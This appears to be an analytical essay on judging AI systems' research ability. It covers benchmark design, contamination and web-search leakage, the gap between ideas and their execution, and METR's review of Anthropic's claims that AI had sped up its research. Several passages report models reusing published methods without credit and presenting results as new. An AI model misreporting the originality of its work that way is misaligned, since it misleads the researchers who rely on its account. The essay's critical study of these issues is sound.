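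Sherburn also reports that models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be correct because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out.

Suppose an expert has 58 points after 20 hours of computing and 60 after 40. A model that is always two points ahead reaches 60 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but it finishes with only 62. Late in a task, a small improvement saves a lot of computing. The efficiency figure is more useful to someone who needs results with little computing, and the final score to someone who needs the best result.

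In Cotra's simple model of AI research, output grows with the square root of computer time, so making each hour of computing count as 2.3 hours would multiply output by about 1.5. That would apply only to work that resembles the eight tasks, and only if the company's current researchers are no better than the experts in the study.

Sherburn keeps the tasks private so that they can't end up in training data. This protects the test but also means that outsiders can't judge how representative the tasks are or look for other kinds of leakage. For example, a new model may have read a recent paper that describes the trick a task depends on. It would then find the trick sooner than an expert who had missed the paper, and its efficiency would look like good judgement. Knowing the literature is useful in real research too, but it helps less on a problem that nobody has written about. (The next section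 covers ways to detect this.)

### Why models can lead on TasteVal and guess on TASTE

A reader could conclude from TasteVal alone that models have better research judgement than experts, or from TASTE alone that they have almost none. The leading model on TasteVal was Opus 5.5, while the leading model on TASTE was the earlier Opus 5, which scored near chance. But the larger difference is in what the models had to do.

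| | TasteVal | TASTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the problem | The test's designers | The proposals differ in which problem they tackle |
| What the model decides | Which experiment to run next | Which of two proposals is better |
| Feedback | A result after every experiment | None |
| Ground truth | A measured score | Researchers' preferences |
| Field | AI research and development | AI safety |

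A model with poor judgement can still succeed if it gets feedback on enough ideas. Suppose one idea in five works and a model chooses at random. It has a 20% chance of finding one that works if it can test only one idea, and an 89% chance if it can test ten. TasteVal limits this advantage by counting the compute each failure uses, so a model that guesses will look inefficient. But unlike TASTE, where every choice is final, TasteVal still lets a model learn from a bad first choice.

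Choosing a problem may also be a separate skill from choosing how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) offers some support for this from political science. It compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, and the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR's finding that models' designs for new evaluations were not useful is consistent with this, since designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring.

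The remaining explanation is that the researchers' judgments in TASTE are sometimes wrong and the models' are sometimes right. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody has carried out the 50 proposals. But it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the models' choices also depended on irrelevant things such as the order of the proposals.

The task from the first section, in which a lab wants a model to pick five of twenty experiments to run over the weekend, falls between the two benchmarks. The experiments will produce clear results, as in TasteVal, but the model has to make all five choices before it sees any results. The lab could get more of the benefit that TasteVal measures by letting the model start with two experiments and choose the other three after those finish.

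### What happens to an idea when someone tries it

A user who says that a model had a brilliant idea has usually read the idea but not yet tried it. Two linked studies show how much can change between reading an idea and trying it.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas. This finding resembles the user's claim but rests on a much more careful method, with many judges and a human comparison.

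In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either a human or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. After the ideas were carried out, their scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

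Unsurprisingly, some ideas turned out to be less effective than they had sounded. The drop in novelty ratings is more interesting, because running an experiment doesn't change how original an idea is. Perhaps the details people had to fill in made the ideas look more ordinary, or the first reviewers had given too much credit for unusual wording.

Random assignment matters because researchers who chose their own projects might have worked harder on the human ideas. But the study included only 43 projects, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so it doesn't show whether ideas from current models would also lose their lead. It does show that even a panel of experts, reading carefully and without knowing the source, can overrate a model's ideas before anyone tries them.

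Users have an additional problem, because they often pick the best-looking idea from a long list. The best-looking idea is likely to be one that the user overrated. How much this matters depends on how closely apparent quality follows real quality, and the first round of TASTE allows a very rough estimate. If two experts' scores follow a normal distribution with correlation r, they will agree on which of two proposals is better with probability

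1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Agreement of 53% implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two experts' scores. If each score is an equally noisy measure of the same real quality, its correlation with that quality is the square root of 0.09, or about 0.3.

Now suppose a model offers 40 ideas. The best-looking one will seem about 2.2 standard deviations better than average, which could reasonably strike the user as brilliant. Its expected real quality is only 0.3 times as far above average, or about 0.7 standard deviations. That would make it better than roughly three-quarters of the list, which is useful but not brilliant. (TASTE's proposals had already been through several rounds of filtering, so they were probably hard to tell apart. On a list that includes some terrible ideas, a user's judgement should do better than this.)

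A user who has already become attached to an idea can still test it with fairly little work. She can write down what result would count as success, then run small pilots of her favourite and of two other ideas picked at random from the same list. If someone else scores the pilots without knowing which idea she preferred, she will learn something about the idea and, after doing this a few times, about her own ability to pick good ones.

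## Making sure the model has not seen the answer

A model that picks the better of two research ideas may only be recalling which one worked, because language models are trained on a large share of published research. Tests of idea quality are especially prone to this problem, since the evaluator has to know how each idea turned out, and most known outcomes are published. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns of a similar problem in benchmarks where models must reproduce or rediscover findings, because the targets come from papers that are very likely in the training data.

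### How the answer reaches the model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes. Suppose a test asks which of two training methods gave better results:

- The test is in the training data. Someone posted the questions and answers online before the developer collected the data.
- The source paper is in the training data. The questions are private, but the evaluator wrote them from a published paper that the model has read.
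- Later events give the outcome away. The model has never seen the original comparison, but it has read a hundred later papers that use one of the methods and none that use the other.
- The pattern is familiar. In most papers the new method beats the old one, so a model can score well by picking whichever sounds newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this in their test of predicting experimental results, and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won.
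- The model finds the answer during the test, through a web search or in files that someone left within its reach.

Keeping the questions private only stops the test itself from leaking. Angulo and colleagues also had coders examine 41 documents, including developers' reports and evaluation papers, and no document addressed all five routes.

The choice of question can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of an evaluator in 2025 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, as someone might have asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the evaluator already has the answer in 2025, it must be "no". In research, a question about whether anyone will ever get a certain method to work has the opposite problem, because only a "yes" can settle it.

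It is harder to check whether the wording gives away the answer. Authors describe their own method in detail and the one it beat in a sentence or two, so a model can tell from the amount of detail which method did better. Wen and colleagues therefore summarised each older method from its own paper where they could, and left out the results.

### How much memorised answers inflate a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the items and always gets those right. If its accuracy on the rest is t, its observed score is

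m + (1 − m)t.

If a model has memorised a fraction m of the items, its true accuracy is the observed score minus m, divided by 1 − m. A model that scores 70% and has memorised 30% of the items has a true accuracy of 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%.

| Share of items memorised | True accuracy behind an observed 70% |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 50% |

If each item offers two choices, a model that scores 70% could be guessing on everything it hasn't memorised.

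The correction assumes that the evaluator knows m, which is rarely true. It also assumes that the model gets every memorised item right. If it gets only 90% of them right, the true accuracy in the example rises to 61%. Finally, t describes the model's ability on the whole test only if the memorised items were about as hard as the others. Famous papers are probably the most likely to be memorised, and their ideas may have been easier or harder to judge than most.

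A model can also remember a result only partly, and this can still improve its score substantially. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies models that forecast events as probabilities. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose a model without any memory of the result would give an idea a 40% chance of working, and the idea worked. Its score would be 0.6 squared, or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

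In their model, a leak matters little when the outcome was obvious, because a forecast made without the leak would have been nearly right. It matters most for surprising results that many people wrote about. Evaluators would also most like to use these results, since predicting them seems to take good judgement.

### Newer, private and newly written items

The simplest defence is to use only results from after the model's training cutoff, as Wen and colleagues did. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs as a guide for users, and that the training data may include some later material. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody updates the model afterwards. The relevant date for a paper is when its results first appeared anywhere, which may be months before the conference. A test also becomes less reliable as new models are released. Wen and colleagues' test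 uses results from June 2024 onwards, so newer models may have been trained on many of its answers.

SoundnessBench tests whether models can spot flawed research plans. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis using only plans from the 2026 conference and models with training cutoffs early enough not to have seen them. If models had been recalling how reviewers judged the older papers, they should have done clearly worse on the new ones, but the share of unsound plans they approved was only slightly higher, at 77% compared with 74% in the full set. Recall should normally raise a score, so contamination is a much more serious objection to a high score than to a low one like this.

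Private questions protect against copying only as long as they stay private. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained on them, though access alone doesn't show that it did. Testing a model can also expose the questions. When the First Proof team tried out their problems, they turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. They did the trial runs for the second batch through a service that kept no data.

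Newly written questions are the least likely to have been seen by the model, but they take the most work to produce. The First Proof team estimates that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each can be used only once. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later reused the First Proof questions, and had to block its agents from the First Proof website and GitHub and check which pages they had visited.

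Writing new problems in the style of an existing benchmark can also show how much scores on the original are inflated. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites GSM1k, a careful re-creation of a popular set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on the original set.

### Searching during the test

A model with web access can get around all of these precautions by looking up the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from one well-known test. The effect on scores was at most 4%, partly because agents could already answer many of the questions.

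Many evaluators let the model search the web but limit the results to pages dated before a cutoff. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article.

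On a subset of questions where a page gave away the answer, a model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the leaky ones. Always guessing 50% would have scored 0.25, so the model had almost no forecasting skill on these questions, but relying on the date filter would have made it look good.

Stricter filtering reduces leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of the search results that remained after filtering stated a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks are independent, an agent that reads 50 such results still has about an even chance of seeing at least one leak, though the leaked fact may be irrelevant to the question. A fixed collection of old pages is safer than a live search.

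A lab can leak answers through its own files. The test suggested in the first section uses twenty of last year's proposals, with the results removed from the logs. If the model can also read the lab's code, it may learn from the code's history which methods the lab adopted and which it deleted. The lab should give the model a copy of the code from before the experiments and use the original text of the proposals.

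### Testing for recall

To check whether a model has seen a paper, an evaluator can give it only the title and authors and ask for the method and main findings. Correct details that nobody could guess from the title, such as an odd failure in the third experiment, are good evidence of recall. The evaluator should ask the same about a few papers that came out after the model's release, to see how much it can guess. Asking whether the model recognises a paper is a much weaker test, because it may say yes to a paper it can't have seen. A model that fails to recall a paper may still have seen it and kept a vague sense that the method worked.

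Another approach is to hide what makes the paper recognisable. Ho and colleagues masked method names and other identifying phrases, and their overall results changed by about one percentage point. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on recent biomedical studies, includes runs without the study's data, which show how often an agent can get the right answer without analysing the data.

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff can easily mislead. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that were settled after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could be in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions. Knowledge of the period just before the cutoff helps models with events soon afterwards, which produces the same pattern of scores as memorisation.

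*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's predictions for periods its training data might have covered with its predictions for later periods. The model had a correct topic among its top five predictions 74.4% of the time for the earlier periods and 72.8% for the later ones. This comparison settles little, because the interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to +8.5 percentage points and the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. The researchers declined to call their benchmark free of contamination for these reasons.

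A second model can help show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from memorisation. Suppose a model scores 72% on ideas from before its cutoff and 60% on later ones. A similar model, whose cutoff came before both sets of outcomes, scores 66% and 59%. The second model's seven-point drop can't come from memorisation, so memorisation may explain only about five points of the first model's 12-point drop. This estimate holds only if both models would otherwise lose accuracy at the same rate. Using this and a related method, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage in leading models. In five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested.

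Rewording the questions takes little work, and a large drop in the score suggests that the model had memorised the text. But the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model has not seen the answer, because a model that remembers which method won will remember it in any wording. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

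Having seen a question doesn't always help a model, either. In a *CleanScore* (2026) experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model on test questions. They needed its accuracy on those questions to rise by at least five points relative to unseen questions. It fell 22 points behind instead, so they had to correct the leaked material and start again. The m in the correction formula should therefore count the answers a model can recall, which may be far fewer than those in its training data.

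### The newest ideas have no known outcome

A model can't have memorised the result of an idea that nobody has tried. But then the evaluator doesn't know the result either.

| Ideas used in the test | Risk of recall | Available ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published before the cutoff | High | Results, reviews and citations |
| Published after the cutoff | Low without web search, until the next model | Results and reviews, but few citations |
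| New and untried | Very low | Experts' preferences |
| New, and tried for the test | Very low | Results, at the cost of running every experiment |

TASTE uses new proposals, so it relies on experts' preferences to judge them. TasteVal runs experiments instead, and keeps the cost down by choosing tasks that give results within hours or days.

Getting unseen test cases takes much more work when they are ordinary research projects. Wen and colleagues tried their system on 35 unpublished ideas, which had taken researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out. That is about 3,600 hours of skilled work for only 33 usable comparisons. With so few, the system's 63.6% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 47% to 78%, so the result is compatible with guessing and also with no drop from the 77% on published ideas.

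A cheaper way to make sure a model has not seen the answers is to record its predictions now and score them when the results come in, though by then the lab may be using a newer model. The lab has to follow up every idea, including those it abandoned, because scoring only the published ones would bring back the bias towards successes.

Mathematics partly avoids the trade-off, because a person or a computer can check a proof even if nobody has proved the statement before. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses this to test models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

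### A researcher's own unpublished problem

User reports have an advantage over public benchmarks here. A researcher who gives a model a problem from her current work knows that she hasn't published the answer, and nobody chose the problem because it would be easy to mark. First Proof makes a formal test out of such problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof for each of seven out of ten new problems. One proof impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution. Seven out of ten on new problems is much better evidence of mathematical ability than the same score on published ones.

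A researcher who has already solved the problem may still hint at the solution in her prompt, and some chatbots carry over information from earlier conversations. She should write the question as she would have before she knew the answer, and ask it from an account she has never used for the project.

A bigger difficulty is that someone else may have already published the answer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an Erdős problem, apparently solved by AI in January 2026, that turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese contest for selecting olympiad competitors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes running an AI system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The system addressed 13 of them, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature.

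A question that arose last month is less likely to have a forgotten solution than one of Erdős's problems, which have been public for decades. But even a new question can have an answer in the literature. The First Proof organisers dropped two candidate problems from their second batch because the answers followed quickly from existing papers, which the mathematicians who proposed the problems had apparently missed.

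A failed search can't prove that an answer is new. For Erdős problem 728, a volunteer looked for an earlier solution and found none. The volunteer had a good record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still allows that one may exist. Even so, a failed search by someone with that record is much stronger evidence that the answer is new than the model's own report that it found nothing.

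### Old ideas in new words

Even when the problem is new, the model may be reusing someone else's method. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied work in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the experts found that the model had copied a method outright or borrowed a large part of it without credit, and the original researchers agreed. Including cases where the original researchers could not be reached, the share was 36%.

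The documents included four sample proposals from the study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than human ones. Two of the four had this problem. One used "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method matched that paper step by step. The study's reviewers were scoring novelty and other qualities, not looking for a source.

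Telling experts to assume plagiarism may have made them too quick to find it, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered the experts' similarity score substantially. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't run the same search on human proposals, so we can't tell how much worse the models were than people. Because the models date from 2024, the 24% probably matters less today than the finding that experts can miss copying unless they look for it.

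Later models also reuse work without credit. One problem in First Proof's second batch resembled a problem its author had solved in an earlier paper, and three of the four systems solved it by adapting the earlier proof. Several solutions followed the paper's wording line by line and kept its labels, but never cited it. The proofs were useful and the adaptation took skill, but a user who had not read the earlier paper could easily have credited the model with the whole idea.

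In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes how such a mistake can spread. The model reports only that it couldn't find the result anywhere, and the user then announces it as new. Claims that a model reasoned its way to a result can be partly tested even without searchable training data, though Mossel argues that they can't. Finding the result in an older paper would refute a claim of novelty, and a proof that answers a truly new question can't have been copied whole. But Mossel is right that outsiders can't see how much of the method the model had read.

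Software cannot yet reliably replace a specialist in detecting copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise existing papers as new proposals, then tested whether various tools could detect the copying. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the copies when given the original, but only 69% when it had to search for it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it was given. Current models are better at searching, so they are worth trying, but finding the right paper is still the hard part.

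A user who gets an exciting idea from a model should ask a specialist which existing paper it most resembles, rather than whether it seems new, because the first question prompts the specialist to search. If the specialist finds a 2023 paper with the same method under another name, the user's story is no longer evidence that the model can invent methods. She may still be better off, because she can learn from the paper how well the method worked.

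## Weighing what AI companies and their staff say

Staff at AI companies use models every day on unpublished research, where a model can't have memorised the answer. They often have models that outsiders can't try, and they see the failures as well as the successes. Their reports also call for caution, because many of them have money or careers that depend on the company, some want governments to adopt a particular policy, and their employers keep much of the evidence secret.

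In 2026, access to unreleased models affected how fast Anthropic's progress appeared to be. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the company's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models made that argument hard to defend. Anthropic's index of capabilities implied a speedup of at least 1.5x in late September, and 1.9x once the newest internal models were included.

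A company's motives can be hard to read because it may have reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. In November 2026, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, described the sale as possibly the biggest of its kind ever. Anthropic therefore stood to gain by appearing to make fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also urged AI developers in September to slow down, and evidence of very fast progress supports that appeal. But Anthropic had a reason to report a low figure too, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. An evaluator who assumes that companies always exaggerate will sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

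A company's secrecy can weaken its evidence more than its motives do. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the unusually large improvement in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly". Outsiders have to trust both the researchers, who may want credit for their own ideas, and the employer that interviewed them.

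### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment, which estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled (see the first section), is the best available example of how outsiders can check what insiders say. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full time between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

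METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Because METR was checking the company's records, it could more easily find errors in how Anthropic interpreted its data than in the data itself.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure it could publish was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

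| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4x |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, other assumptions gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

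METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so adding their models could distort the comparison. Another difficulty is that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The index alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled. Most of METR's team judged that it had, but they also relied on other evidence, much of which isn't public.

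METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of current progress, and without AI the pace would still be about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure how to divide the credit between AI and everything else. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

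### How much weight METR gave to staff opinion

The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October came from informal emoji polls on the company's Slack. Brinsa writes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That seems right, because an emoji vote takes a few seconds, colleagues can see it, and voters may have different ideas of what "12 times faster" means.

The interviews gave METR explanations it could compare with other evidence. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. AI could speed up research this way, and an evaluator could check by counting experiments. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI, so a reporter who spoke to only one of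 these people could have attributed it to either AI or hiring.

Earlier figures from Anthropic's staff had already drawn doubts. When the company released Opus 4.5, the heaviest users among its staff reported a median productivity uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Hjalmar Wijk, in a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong, suspected that these numbers were inflated. The figure for Mythos Preview was 4x. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic had not explained what "productivity uplift" meant, what the survey had asked, or how far the company believed the answer. Redwood put the true figure at about 1.55x, with low confidence.

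Redwood's disagreement with Anthropic depends on a definition. Redwood asks how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is now with AI. It calls the answer L, and assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one-third from more training compute. If the computing available for experiments stays fixed, then

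pace of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3.

A true uplift of 4x would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is why Redwood found the claim startling. The same formula can be used to estimate uplift from METR's results. Progress at 1.4 times the old pace would require an uplift of about 2.4x, and progress at twice the old pace would require 5.3x. Staff would need to be about 12 times as fast only if progress were 2.9 times the old pace, the top of METR's range.

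This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the polls overstated the uplift. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a doubling could require an uplift of anywhere from 3.7x to 21x. The formula also doesn't account for discoveries becoming harder to find, which is why Cotra's estimate of the required uplift is higher, at about 10x.

Anthropic had expected that progress would double only at an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it saw with Mythos Preview. If METR is right, progress had already doubled by the time staff were reporting 12x. The polls were poor evidence of how productive people were, and Anthropic's reassuring conversion from uplift to progress was probably wrong too.

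### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and state whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle the matter.

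Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to speed up their research. This is plausible, since competitors would want a method that makes research faster, but it will always be a reason to redact the best evidence.

METR reported several facts that could make readers trust it less. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence that this worry did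 not determine what it wrote.

METR's access also let it compare a public statement by Anthropic with the private evidence behind it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relates that the risk report Anthropic published in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

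The public wording was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would naturally have imagined a figure well below 2, such as 1.4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

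By early November, Anthropic was warning in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. But the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared it with the 19 months before October 2025. METR listed an unusually slow period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high, and doubling a slow pace might not meet the policy's definition.

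### A survey of sixteen employees

Company surveys can also mislead because of how they are designed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

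METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the staff survey. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%. The survey's opening line said that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

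Five of the 16 people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up makes sense when a question is confusing, but Anthropic did so only with people whose answers implied more risk. If three people misread a question and answer too high, and three others misread it and answer too low, contacting only the first three corrects half of the mistakes and biases the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still counted that person as a "no".

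METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, a record of how long each person had used the model, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or a space to write any percentage.

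Redwood's recommendations concern what the survey should ask. "How much more productive does AI make you?" could mean any of these:

- How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to make the company as well off as it is now?
- How many times more staff of the same kind would the company need, without AI, to be as well off?
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
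- What share of the work did AI do?

Different ways of describing AI's uplift can give enormously different answers. Ten times as many people are much less useful than the same people working ten times as fast, because a large team spends time coordinating and has to split up work that is hard to split. Nor does AI writing 90% of the code mean a tenfold uplift, since it could still leave most of the difficult decisions to people.

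Redwood also wants companies to publish the question and how long people spent answering it. METR asked for more respondents, while Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the definitions, even if they are not typical. Redwood's preference seems better for this question, because most developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect in the same direction, and a larger sample would only have given a more precise wrong answer. Ideally, an outside organisation would ask the same questions at every company.

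Chan and colleagues recommend combining more than a dozen metrics, including staff surveys, because each has weaknesses. They suggest surveying safety and capabilities teams to see whether AI helps one more than the other. Companies could also track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing, and what share of research spending goes on capital rather than labour. Some metrics are more informative in pairs. For example, if a company lets AI make more of its high-stakes decisions and also finds more defects in AI's work, that is more worrying than either trend alone.

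Chan and colleagues think it is relatively straightforward to track how a company divides its computing, which is close to what Anthropic stopped METR from checking. For companies that won't publish these numbers, they propose confidential reports to governments, which could then release industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets but couldn't be used to confirm any one company's claim.

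### Records of real work

A company's records of its agents' work resemble both testimony and benchmarks. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Failures were counted, as in a benchmark, and the tasks were real work, which few benchmarks can offer. But OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI decided what counted as success and which results to publish.

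The choice of tasks can hide progress or create the appearance of it. Suppose staff give agents 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and the agents complete 60% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 46%. Impressed, staff give them 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones the next month. The agents improve to 70% on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, but the overall rate falls to 42%. If staff instead became more cautious and chose easier tasks, the rate could rise without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's separate figures for different kinds of work are therefore more useful than an average. The 25% success rate it reports for writing code that serves models to users is also easier to believe than a high number, because it is unflattering to the company.

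Records of output need more interpretation. Kwa used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before to estimate researchers' uplift. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful as it used to be, and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula that Kwa used elsewhere, eight times the code doubles output if coding is a third of the work, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of that code is unnecessary, the gain falls to about 1.6x.

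Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Yet The News International reported that Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

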